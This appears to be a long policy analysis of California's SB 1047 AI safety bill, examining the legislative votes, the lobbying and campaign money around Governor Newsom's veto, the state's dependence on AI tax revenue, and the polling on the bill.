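If votes had depended mainly on how strict the bill was, the amendments should have increased its support. They may have won some votes, and the bill might have failed on the floor without them, since it had no votes to spare when the roll closed. But any gain was too small to outweigh the pressure against the bill, most likely from the opposition campaign, which was far more intense in August than in April. The two effects are also hard to measure separately because the concessions and the heaviest opposition came within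 days of each other.

Noes in the Senate rose from one in May to nine, even though Wiener told senators on 29 August that the Assembly's amendments had "significantly narrowed" what the bill required of developers. The ayes fell by only two, and the number of senators not voting fell from seven to one, so most of the new noes probably came from senators who had not voted in May.

The Senate had nine Republicans by then, which suggests a vote along party lines. Many other bills that day, including ones on street design, health data and construction contracts, had similar announced counts, with 28 to 31 ayes and eight to ten noes. Nobody debated SB 1047 before the vote. The Senate seems to have treated one of the most contested bills in the country as ordinary party business, perhaps because its Democrats had already committed themselves in May and the bill was a colleague's.

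The 30 votes show that the Democratic majority in the Senate stayed together through three months of opposition, but I would not read much enthusiasm into votes of that kind. The Assembly vote is better evidence of what members thought, because they visibly disagreed there.

### Six votes short of an override

In late August, SB 1047 passed the Senate with three votes more than the 27 needed to override Newsom's veto, but it passed the Assembly with six fewer than the 54 needed. In the veto models, the override pivot was therefore in the Assembly.

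If the 48 ayes had held, supporters could have found the six votes they still needed among the nine Democrats who had not voted. Had Mathis and Waldron dropped out, to avoid helping Democrats in a Democratic quarrel or for any other reason, supporters would have needed eight of the nine. The 62 Democrats could also have overridden the veto without Republican help, with eight votes to spare. The obstacle was the number of Democrats willing to oppose their own governor over this bill. That was never tested, as the log reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* contains no motion to take up the veto.

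California's legislature has not overridden a governor's veto since about 1979, when a Democratic legislature overrode Jerry Brown, also a Democrat. Since then, governors of both parties have vetoed thousands of bills, many of which had passed with far more than two-thirds of the vote. The lack of an override therefore doesn't show that support for SB 1047 had collapsed. Most of the bills in the sample from 28 August received at least the 54 Assembly votes that an override requires. A majority of that size is normal in Sacramento and is weak evidence of whether members would vote to override a governor.

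This restraint has several plausible explanations. Legislators need the governor to sign their other bills and cooperate on the budget. Most vetoes of important bills also come after the legislature has finished its regular work for the year. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 about five weeks before the November election, so an override would have meant bringing members back from their districts to start a public fight within the majority party. Legislative leaders would have had to organize this and had little to gain from it.

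An override was so unlikely, whatever members thought of the bill, that the lack of one is barely evidence for any of the three readings over the others. The legislature would probably have let the veto stand whether it badly wanted SB 1047 or was relieved to see it vetoed. Because there had been no override in forty-five years, the simple pivot model's inference that the pivotal member preferred no law is also very weak.

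The record limits what can be concluded from the veto-player reading. The legislature had the formal power to enact SB 1047 over Newsom's veto, and Democrats held enough seats to do so. They can be called willing only in the sense that they were willing to pass the bill and send it to him, which is a lower standard than being willing to accept the consequences of overriding him.

### Were the votes cheap?

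The strongest reason to discount the majorities is that some members may have disliked the bill and voted for it only because they expected a veto. Suppose a member thinks the law would do 10 units of harm and that voting for it would earn her 2 units of credit. If her vote decides whether the bill passes, voting for it is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of a veto is above 80 percent. At even odds, she would expect 5 units of harm in exchange for 2 of credit. These numbers are invented, but a member with serious objections would need to be fairly sure of a veto before casting the deciding vote for the bill.

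Newsom vetoed roughly one in six of the bills that reached him in 2024, and a veto of SB 1047 was surely more likely than that. He had warned in the spring against overregulating AI, and on 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to him asking for a veto. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill the next day. But he had not announced a decision, and he made his remark about the bill's "chilling effect" in September, after both chambers had voted. A well-informed member in late August could reasonably have thought a veto more likely than not, but she probably could not have been sure of one.

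The intervention from Congress also made voting aye politically riskier. Assembly members were hearing from prominent figures in their own party, as well as from industry, that the bill was bad. A member who expected a veto and wanted to avoid trouble with either side would have found abstaining more attractive than voting aye, and seven Democrats who were present did abstain.

The roll call also weakens the argument that members risked little by voting yes. If they had widely believed that, the bill should have passed quickly and with the usual large total. Instead it took eight calls to reach 41 votes, and the final count was lower than for any other bill in the sample. The lobbying that Wood described also suggests that opponents thought the Assembly vote mattered, although they may only have wanted a second chance to kill the bill in case Newsom signed it.

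The argument still holds in one form, because an aye vote can carry little risk even without a veto. If the member in the example thinks her vote has only a one-in-ten chance of deciding the outcome, the expected harm at even odds of a veto drops from 5 units to half a unit, well below the 2 units of credit she gains. This plausibly describes many Democratic senators on 29 August, whose side had nine votes more than it needed, and certainly describes the seven Assembly members who added their ayes after the announcement. It fits the last members to vote before the roll closed much less well, since the bill would have failed without them.

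The floor speeches are mixed evidence. None of the five speakers mentioned Newsom or a possible veto. Bennett, Zbur and Muratsuchi all argued that California had to act because Congress would not, which is an argument for having the law. Wood agreed, but he also urged members to "make a statement and pass the bill" in the hope of spurring Congress. This was open position-taking, but not the kind the skeptics have in mind, because Wood wanted the statement to lead to regulation. He and Muratsuchi admitted that they did not fully understand AI, so some supporters may have wanted to do something about the technology without being strongly attached to these particular rules.

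A narrow majority of the Assembly was probably prepared to see SB 1047 become law, and a few more members were happy to be counted in favor once it had passed. If so, the legislature as a whole was not just pretending to support the bill. But that majority would be thinner than the 48 to 16 vote suggests, and eight fewer ayes would have stopped the bill before it reached Newsom.

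## Lobbying, campaign money and the state's dependence on AI revenue

The companies and investors who opposed SB 1047 lobbied the legislature, which passed the bill anyway, and then lobbied Governor Newsom, who vetoed it. On the veto-player reading, the bill failed because of this second round of lobbying. But Newsom might have vetoed it anyway, and its supporters were lobbying him too.

### The campaign against the bill

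Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte wrote the most detailed account of the lobbying, for Politico. It circulated as *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), but a notice from the Center for AI Policy (2024), a nonprofit quoted in the article, gives the headline as *How California politics killed a nationally important AI bill*.

The AI developers Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator, the California Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. Many opponents worried most about the bill's effect on open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot recall such a model after releasing it, and Meta did not want to be liable for what strangers did with one. According to Pluribus News, the Andreessen Horowitz partner Anjney Midha warned in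 June of the precedent the bill would set, while Chamber of Progress said the bill was based on "science fiction fantasies".

Some of the early pressure fell on Wiener. White and Korte describe a July event at Y Combinator where startup founders grilled him. Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's AI research group Google Brain, also made a surprise appearance there to attack the bill, they write. Meta held events in San Francisco to rally startups against it, according to the National Organization for Women's *In Dreamforce ‘stunt,’ Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*.

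The opponents also had help from Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, represents part of Silicon Valley. She wrote to Newsom and to the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, whose district overlaps with hers, and before a key vote she personally asked other state legislators to reject the bill. She also joined Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and five other California Democrats in signing the August letter asking Newsom to veto the bill (Roll Call, 2024). They argued that it focused on hypothetical catastrophes, neglected harms AI was already causing, and put the state's economy at risk for little gain in safety.

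Transformer pointed out that Google, which lobbied hard against the bill, was a major donor to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. The donations are a reason for suspicion, but a member of Congress whose constituents work for AI companies might oppose such a bill without them. Pelosi's motives are even harder to determine. She called the bill "ill informed", and she was close to Newsom. But Wiener wanted her seat in Congress, and White and Korte report that many people saw her statement as an attempt to weaken him before a contest with her daughter.

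The opponents' best connections were to the governor. White and Korte report that opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some run by people with ties to Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a friend of Newsom's whose birthday dinner the governor had attended in 2020 against his own pandemic guidance. Ron Conway, an investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener in San Francisco politics, also opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI urged Newsom not to sign, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI and that a patchwork of state laws would be confusing.

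### The campaign for the bill

SB 1047 had three "sponsors", the term in Sacramento for outside groups that help draft and promote a bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit, was concerned about catastrophic risk. Encode Justice, now called Encode, was a youth organization. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster that academics and others could use without raising money from investors. The final bill included this proposal.

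The coalition behind the bill grew well beyond people who worried about AI catastrophe. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the state's labor federation both supported it, according to Pluribus News. The actor Mark Ruffalo recorded a video asking Newsom not to "bow to the billionaires", then joined more than 125 people in entertainment in a letter asking him to sign the bill. The National Organization for Women, youth groups and doctors took part in an online press conference with Wiener in September. Supporters counted more than 4,000 people who called the governor's office that month.

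Some in the industry also supported the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was developing frontier models, endorsed it in late August despite having once called Wiener an "utter scumbag". More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including companies that opposed the bill, asked Newsom to sign it. Among prominent AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li and Ng opposed it.

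Anthropic's position was more qualified. In July it said it would support the bill if Wiener amended it, and he adopted many of its suggestions. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain. The letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, but it weakened the claim that no serious developer could operate under it, since Anthropic would have had to comply.

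| Date in 2024 | Who | Audience | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Startup founders at Y Combinator | Wiener | Against |
| 15 August | Eight House Democrats | Newsom | Against |
| 16 August | Nancy Pelosi | Public | Against |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Wiener | Against |
| 21 August | Anthropic | Newsom | Qualified support |
| 26 August | Elon Musk | Public | For |
| 9 September | Current and former AI company employees | Newsom | For |
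| Late September | Hollywood letter | Newsom | For |

Supporters wrote most of the prominent public appeals to Newsom after the bill passed. This doesn't mean they lobbied him harder, because unions and film stars gain from publicity, while an investor who can call the governor directly doesn't need to write an open letter.

### What the disclosure reports leave out

California requires organizations that pay lobbyists to file quarterly reports with the secretary of state. Each report gives the total spent and lists the bills the organization lobbied on and the agencies it lobbied, including the governor's office. It doesn't show how much the organization spent on each bill or what position it took.

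If a company reports spending $400,000 in a quarter and lists 40 bills, it may have spent $10,000 on each or nearly everything on one. Google also spent heavily in the summer of 2024 fighting a bill that would have made it pay news publishers, so its total would be a very poor guide to what it spent on SB 1047. Adding up the opponents' totals would overstate what they spent against SB 1047, possibly by a great deal. The same is true for the supporters, since the labor federation lobbies on hundreds of bills.

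The reports also omit some of the contacts that mattered most here. A donor who calls the governor on his own behalf, unpaid, doesn't count as a lobbyist. The state system doesn't cover conversations between companies and members of Congress, even when they lead to a letter about a state bill. Campaign contributions appear in separate filings, which list the donor and the amount but not the reason. The records can show that a company had access to Newsom's office, but not what anyone told him.

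### Lobbying in the legislature

Lobbying led Wiener to amend SB 1047 in August. Most opponents still wanted the bill defeated, but the legislature passed it.

California legislators cannot always resist the technology industry. In the session in which they passed SB 1047, they failed to pass a bill against discrimination by automated systems. KQED reported that nearly 100 companies had opposed it, including the insurer Blue Shield of California, the dating app company Bumble and the drug maker Pfizer. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, which would have let people know when AI was making an important decision about them and let them appeal the result. The bill passed the Assembly and two Senate committees before she held it back in the last hours of the session. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry*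 (2025) attributed this partly to the industry's concerns.

The difference may come from who would have had to comply. SB 1047 applied to a handful of developers, mostly in and around San Francisco. Rules on automated hiring or lending apply to employers and banks in every district, so many more legislators hear complaints from companies that matter to them. If so, the Assembly's vote for SB 1047 reflects the bill's narrow reach as well as legislators' independence.

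Even these failures involved the governor. Johnson reports in *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation* that AB 1018 was delayed to allow more time for talks with Newsom and the bill's more than 70 opponents. A legislator who expects a veto may withdraw a bill that could have passed, and the legislature then appears to have stopped it. The record of AB 1018 therefore doesn't show how much of the delay was due to lobbyists' influence on legislators and how much was due to the governor.

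### Did lobbying change the governor's decision?

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, noted that observers had named lobbying and the opposition of House Democrats as key factors in the veto. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed the veto to an industry pressure campaign. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told White and Korte that angering technology donors frightens anyone considering a run for president in the next four to eight years.

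Newsom's behavior in September gives this view some support. He took nearly all the time he had to decide on the bill. On 17 September he signed bills on AI-generated election deception at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, and said he was still considering SB 1047. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, is the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Fortune (2024) quotes Newsom as worrying about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Harm to open models was one of the opponents' main arguments.

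But the same remarks can support the opposite conclusion. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reported that Newsom told Benioff that California dominated AI and he didn't want to lose that. He had been saying similar things for months. At a symposium in May, well before the letter from Congress and Pelosi's statement, he said the state should respond to people in the industry who wanted regulation, but warned against overregulating an important business, according to Lookout.

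Newsom had also refused to restrict the industry on other subjects. In 2023 he vetoed a bill the Teamsters had fought for, which would have required human safety drivers in self-driving trucks. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labor federation, said of him, "His favorite word is 'innovation.'" White and Korte called the veto of SB 1047 one of his least surprising decisions of the year, and they don't describe him favoring the bill at any point. They also report that opponents placed more hope in him with each vote they lost, which suggests that the opponents already expected him to be sympathetic.

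His statement that he was undecided is therefore weak evidence that he was. A governor who has privately settled on a veto may still say he is thinking about it, because that keeps supporters polite and spares him two more weeks of questions about a decision he can't take back.

Newsom's presidential ambitions don't establish whether donors influenced the veto either. He could not run for governor again, so donors had less to offer him in state politics. KQED noted that his presidential ambitions were presumably on hold because Kamala Harris was then the Democratic nominee. He might still have cared about donors he would need in 2028 or 2032, but he also had to consider the unions and Hollywood figures who supported the bill, who also matter in Democratic primaries.

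#### How much would lobbying have had to do?

Lobbying can have a large effect on a governor and still be unlikely to explain his veto. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Newsom would have had a 35 percent chance of signing SB 1047 without its opponents' lobbying, and that the lobbying cut this to 10 percent. Out of 100 governors in that position, 65 would veto the bill anyway, 25 would veto it only because of the lobbying, and 10 would sign. Lobbying would therefore explain 25 of the 90 vetoes, or 28 percent.

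For lobbying to be the more likely explanation in this example, more than 45 of the 90 vetoes would have to depend on it, so Newsom would need to have had a better than 55 percent chance of signing without it. Whatever the numbers, anyone who thinks lobbying probably changed the outcome must also think he would probably have signed without it. The evidence from before August suggests he would not have, but it is fairly weak because he was speaking about AI regulation in general and the August amendments had not yet softened the bill.

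This calculation assumes that the supporters would have kept up their own campaign, and it counts only lobbying on this bill. Newsom had known technology executives and investors since his years in San Francisco politics, including seven as mayor, and those friendships may have shaped his idea of what makes California prosperous long before SB 1047 existed. If so, the industry influenced the veto even if nobody changed his mind in September.

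The distinction matters for forecasting. If a burst of lobbying in the last few weeks turned Newsom against the bill, better-organized supporters or a less accessible governor might have saved it. A settled belief that the state should avoid burdening its leading industry would be much harder for supporters to overcome, whether it came from friendships, evidence or the state's finances.

Lobbying probably strengthened an inclination Newsom already had. It may have given him arguments and assured him that prominent Democrats would defend a veto. The record does not support the stronger claim that he was going to sign the bill until donors stopped him.

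### Influence without lobbying

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business influences government even when no one lobbies. He pointed out that private companies in a market economy decide where to invest and how many people to hire. Officials can't order them to invest or hire more, yet voters blame officials when jobs disappear. Officials therefore try to keep companies willing to invest, and they consider how companies will react to a policy before anyone complains.

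Lindblom took the argument further in his 1982 essay *The Market as Prison*. When a reform lowers expected profits, companies invest less, even if they don't coordinate or intend to punish anyone. Unemployment rises, and officials learn to avoid such reforms. A government's reliance on an industry for taxes and jobs is called structural dependence, and it would barely show up in a lobbying report.

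California's largest source of revenue is the personal income tax. Many technology companies pay employees partly in shares, which the state taxes like wages once the employees fully own them, so the tax rises with share prices. Chas Alamo of the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, studied the tax withheld on stock pay at 12 companies. Piedmont Exedra's *California tax revenue getting a boost from AI boom* lists Apple, Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and Meta among them. In 2025 that pay accounted for about 10 percent of all the income tax that employers withheld, up from 6 percent three years earlier, according to the Analyst's figures cited in the blog post *California's AI Revenue Trap* (2026).

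That figure is a share of withholding, not of all state revenue, and it excludes most tax on investors' capital gains. Some of the companies also earn much of their money outside AI. Other estimates suggest how much the budget depends on the market. The State of California's later budget documents raised the personal income tax forecast by $36.7 billion over the budget window, excluding a change in how some businesses pay, citing mainly stronger stock prices and wages. In November 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2025) attributed double-digit growth in income tax collections to enthusiasm about AI.

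The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) forecast a deficit of $2 billion at the end of 2027–28, but annual deficits of more than $30 billion if enthusiasm for AI ended and the stock market crashed during 2027. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) put the deficit in that case at $35 billion by 2028–29.

#### Does this explain the veto?

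Newsom's allies and critics both thought he had the industry's economic value in mind. Jim Wunderman, who leads the Bay Area Council, a business coalition, told White and Korte that Newsom understood that technology was the state's major business. The investor Kim-Mai Cutler thought he was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organized local opposition, especially one opposed by the industry that caused the largest swings in the state's income tax revenue. The state had recently gone from a huge surplus to a large deficit.

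Most of the revenue figures above, however, date from after the veto, so they show what California stood to lose in 2025 and 2026 and can only suggest what worried Newsom in 2024. It is also unclear how much of that revenue SB 1047 would have put at risk. Nvidia and Broadcom mainly sell chips and equipment, while the bill put its safety duties on developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so their employees could not yet sell shares on the stock market. The bill would have greatly reduced tax revenue only if it had damaged AI investment more generally or driven companies out of the state.

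OpenAI warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener answered that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters. Moving to Texas would not have exempted a company unless it also gave up the California market. That makes the threat to leave less credible, although founders might still have started new companies elsewhere because they disliked the state's general attitude.

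Legislators depend on the same revenue, since they pass the budget. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, one of the seven Democrats who voted against SB 1047, later told Capitol Weekly, "The state budget is at the mercy of the stock market." But the legislature passed the bill, which counts against a strong version of Lindblom's argument. One could answer that legislators leave the economy to the governor, who proposes the budget and gets more of the blame when it goes wrong. The dependence would then affect the whole state but influence the governor much more than other officials, and it would be hard to tell the unwillingness and veto-player readings apart.

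Comparing 2024 with 2026 is a better test, because California depended more on AI revenue in 2026. If that dependence had been decisive, Newsom should have grown more cautious about regulating AI, yet he asked for power to shut down AI systems. *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* (Walters, 2026) described politicians trying to get tougher on AI while relying on its stock proceeds to support the budget. Public fear had grown along with the revenue, and for the moment fear seemed to have more effect on what politicians proposed.

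This still does not refute structural dependence. A proposal costs the state nothing until it becomes law, and Newsom was about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would have to deal with any fall in revenue. Lindblom's mechanism would also be strongest when a shutdown was under discussion, because ordering a leading company to turn off its main product could depress share prices within hours. SB 1047's reporting duties were never likely to do that.

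### Where the money went after the veto

Fortune (2026) traced AI companies' serious involvement in American elections to the 2024 fight over SB 1047. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Its donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

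Fortune (2025) reported that the group hoped to copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent $10 million opposing Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary, which she lost. Other politicians could learn from a few well-publicized defeats that crossing the industry could end a career, so the super PAC would not have to spend money against them.

Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Meta set up its own committees, including one for California state elections, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and said it would spend tens of millions of dollars in the state. Sludge (2025) found Meta's California policy director, Mona Pasquil Rogers, a former adviser to Newsom, on the attendee list for a Democratic Governors Association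 gathering, along with an OpenAI representative.

Supporters of more regulation also organized, partly with industry money. By June 2026, Fortune reported, groups favoring AI safety had spent nearly $28 million on that year's elections, more than the $22 million spent by Leading the Future and others on its side. The safety groups' ties to Anthropic make it hard to describe these races as the industry against everyone else.

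#### Alex Bores in New York

The two sides opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, had co-authored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million against him. AInauten's newsletter summary, *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, reports that committees with ties to Anthropic spent about $19 million supporting him and that he lost to Micah Lasher by 35.0 percent to 39.1 percent.

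It is hard to say what Leading the Future's money achieved, even though the result looks like a success for the group. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million promoting the winner, Lasher, whom the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had endorsed. Lasher also supported AI regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers.

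Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin had worked to pass SB 1047, so he had reason to favor this account. Still, the attacks plausibly made an obscure candidate famous. They also brought in some of the $19 million, since donors who cared about AI safety might otherwise have given less attention to one primary.

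#### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener won Pelosi's seat in November 2026 against Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed. He led by 55.5 percent to 44.5 when Chan conceded, according to Zhou and Rivano Barros (2026), in *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*.

Wiener's victory shows that writing the country's most disputed AI bill didn't end his career, even in the city where many of its opponents live. It is much weaker evidence that he overcame the industry's money, because a lot of the money supported him. He and his allies had five times as much as Chan in the primary, according to 48 Hills (2026), a local outlet very critical of him. The Information reported in the summer that Public First, a group favoring AI safety, had given money to support him, and that the rival AI super PACs had not fought each other in his race as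 they had over Bores.

Saikat Chakrabarti, who ran against Wiener in the primary, even complained that he was too close to AI companies. New India Abroad reported Chakrabarti's claims that Wiener had watered down his AI rules after meeting lobbyists and that an AI super PAC was rewarding him for it. Wiener did weaken SB 1047 after talks with the industry. A politician can apparently write AI safety laws and still raise money from people in technology, provided some of them want those laws or like his views on other subjects.

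#### What campaign money could do to later bills

This spending could not have affected the votes on SB 1047, which came a year before Leading the Future existed. A legislator voting on a similar bill in 2026 had more to fear, because the industry by then had large committees ready to spend on elections. In an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), Bores warned that the attacks on him would deter other lawmakers.

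Election results are a poor test of whether he was right. Fortune judged in June that AI companies had received very little for their money across 35 elections, but that count leaves out legislators who decided not to write a bill. Leading the Future also had $31 million left for the November elections, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and candidates can worry about that money before the group spends it.

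If such fears start to shrink the majorities for frontier AI bills, a willing governor will no longer be enough to enact them, and the veto-player reading will fit 2024 better than the years after it. Spending by safety groups could have the opposite effect by assuring a legislator who votes for such a bill that someone will pay for her defense.

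## What voters told pollsters

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both commissioned polls about it in 2024. In the supporters' polls, 59 to 78 percent of respondents favored the bill, while in the opponents' poll only 28 percent did. Most of that gap came from how the pollsters described the bill, which few respondents can have known much about.

### The 2024 polls

The earliest poll was conducted for the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reports that 77 percent of respondents supported the proposal, including 55 percent who supported it strongly. Republicans were nearly as favorable (73 percent) as Democrats (82 percent). The question included no argument against the bill.

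The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants lawmakers to regulate AI aggressively, ran several more polls. Respondents to its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) read that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. They then read supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, followed by opponents' arguments that the bill was fear mongering, would drive companies out of California and would hurt small developers most. They supported the bill by 59 percent to 20. Voters who worked in the technology industry supported it by 64 to 17, according to AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, though a sample of 1,000 can't have included many of them. AIPI's *Poll* of early August found 65 percent support, and another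 late that month found about 70.

The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll with the opposite result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a memo from the polling firm Bold Decision, reported that 46 percent opposed the bill and 28 percent supported it.

After critics complained about the wording of earlier polls, AIPI wrote its September questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the first question in full. The question listed the bill's safety protocols, audits, new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill would concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI, and the supporters' argument about weapons and cyberattacks.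 Voters supported the bill by 62 percent to 25 percent.

That same week, YouGov polled registered voters nationwide, using nearly the same description as David Binder Research. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports 78 percent support.

| Pollster | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose | Unsure or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | 77% | not given | not given |
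| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% | about 10% |
| Bold Decision, promoted by the Chamber | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| YouGov, for a co-sponsor | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% | about 13% |

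### One bill, two descriptions

The two most one-sided questions put to Californians came from David Binder Research and Bold Decision.

| | Binder's question (May) | Bold Decision's question (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies building the next generation of the most powerful AI systems | "small startup companies" |
| What they must do | Test for safety before release, and add reasonable safeguards if a test reveals catastrophic danger | Carry out the orders of "state bureaucrats" at a new agency |
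| What happens if they don't | The attorney general could hold them accountable | Fines that could reach tens of millions of dollars |
| What is at stake | The financial system, the power grid, biological weapons | Jobs and investment that might leave California |
| Result | 77% support | 28% support, 46% oppose |

A change of opinion over the summer can't explain much of this difference, because AIPI found 65 percent support less than a week before Bold Decision began interviewing. Both pollsters surveyed about 1,000 Californians online.

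Bold Decision asked about the bill without mentioning safety testing or what the bill was meant to prevent. Its reference to small startups was also misleading, because the bill covered only very expensive models. The bill did include the new agency at the time, but Wiener removed it three days after the interviews ended. Just before asking about the bill, the pollster told respondents that AI might bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

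The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the survey in The American Prospect under the headline *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*. Lovely reported that the Chamber got the result into an influential Politico newsletter before publishing the full questions. Bold Decision asked an ordinary sample a leading question, which is not quite a push poll. That term usually means a campaign that contacts huge numbers of voters to spread a message under the pretense of polling them.

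The result still suggests that many Californians would have opposed SB 1047 if they had come to believe that it threatened jobs and small companies. In a real ballot measure campaign, voters would have heard that claim many times, along with supporters' answers to it.

#### Asking the same people three ways

The September poll by AIPI and Ball asked the same respondents about the dispute in several ways. On the first question, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. When respondents chose between longer arguments from the two sides, 54 percent agreed more with supporters and 28 percent with opponents. When the pollster also named prominent people and groups on each side, those shares were 48 and 33 percent. None of these pollsters reported a true wording experiment, in which randomly chosen groups answer different versions of a question, but this poll comes closest.

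Democrats account for much of the last drop. Their agreement with the supporters fell from 61 to 50 percent between the second version and the third, while Republicans' rose from 46 to 47. The third version listed Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, among the critics, and Elon Musk among the supporters. Some Democrats were probably influenced by those names. But the arguments also changed, and respondents had already answered other questions, so the poll can't isolate the effect of the names.

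Seen this way, support was broad but fairly soft. Supporters still led by 15 points in the version least favorable to them, but they had lost nearly a quarter of their original support.

#### The missing "not sure"

Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) took its headline from a second question, on whether Newsom should sign the bill. Respondents could answer only "sign it" or "reject it", and they split 80 to 20. In July, AIPI had asked Californians much the same question but let them say they were not sure. In that poll, 52 percent wanted him to sign, 14 percent wanted a veto and 34 percent didn't know. Among those who chose a side, 79 percent were for signing, almost exactly YouGov's figure. The 80 percent in the headline therefore doesn't show how many people may have had no opinion.

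AIPI's respondents were also less certain about what officials should do than about the bill itself. In July, 22 percent were unsure whether they supported it, but 38 percent were unsure whether their legislators should vote for it.

### How much voters cared about the details

More respondents supported the bill's general aim than the regulator it proposed, the Frontier Model Division. In July, 74 percent supported requiring safety measures for advanced AI, while 53 percent supported the division and 34 percent were unsure about it.

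In early August, AIPI asked about changes that Anthropic and others wanted. Respondents preferred keeping the regulator by 56 percent to 16, and 69 percent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. Ten days later, Wiener amended the bill against the majority's preference on both points. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, had called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the stronger bill. That overstates the results, because respondents mostly formed their opinions while reading a web survey. But the polls make it hard to argue that Wiener weakened the bill because voters wanted him to.

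Answers about who should regulate AI depended heavily on the options offered. When Bold Decision made respondents choose between federal and state policy, they preferred federal by 51 percent to 25. AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 47 percent said yes, against 34 percent who wanted only federal rules. In 2025, *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reported that 73 percent of voters nationally wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. Opponents who told legislators in 2024 to wait for Congress could cite voters' preference for national rules, but most voters don't seem to have thought that national rules precluded state ones.

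### Agreement without salience

An issue's salience is how much it matters to people compared with other issues. Someone may tell a pollster that she strongly supports an AI bill and never think about it again.

The 2024 polls provide little evidence of how salient AI was to voters. David Binder Research found that 86 percent considered AI safety rules an important priority for California, but people can call many issues important if they don't have to rank them. Bold Decision found that 87 percent had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, which doesn't mean they had heard of SB 1047. None of the published questions from Bold Decision's poll, YouGov's poll or AIPI's July survey asked whether respondents already knew of the bill. AIPI, which had reason to stress public demand, conceded in its releases that AI was less salient than other political topics.

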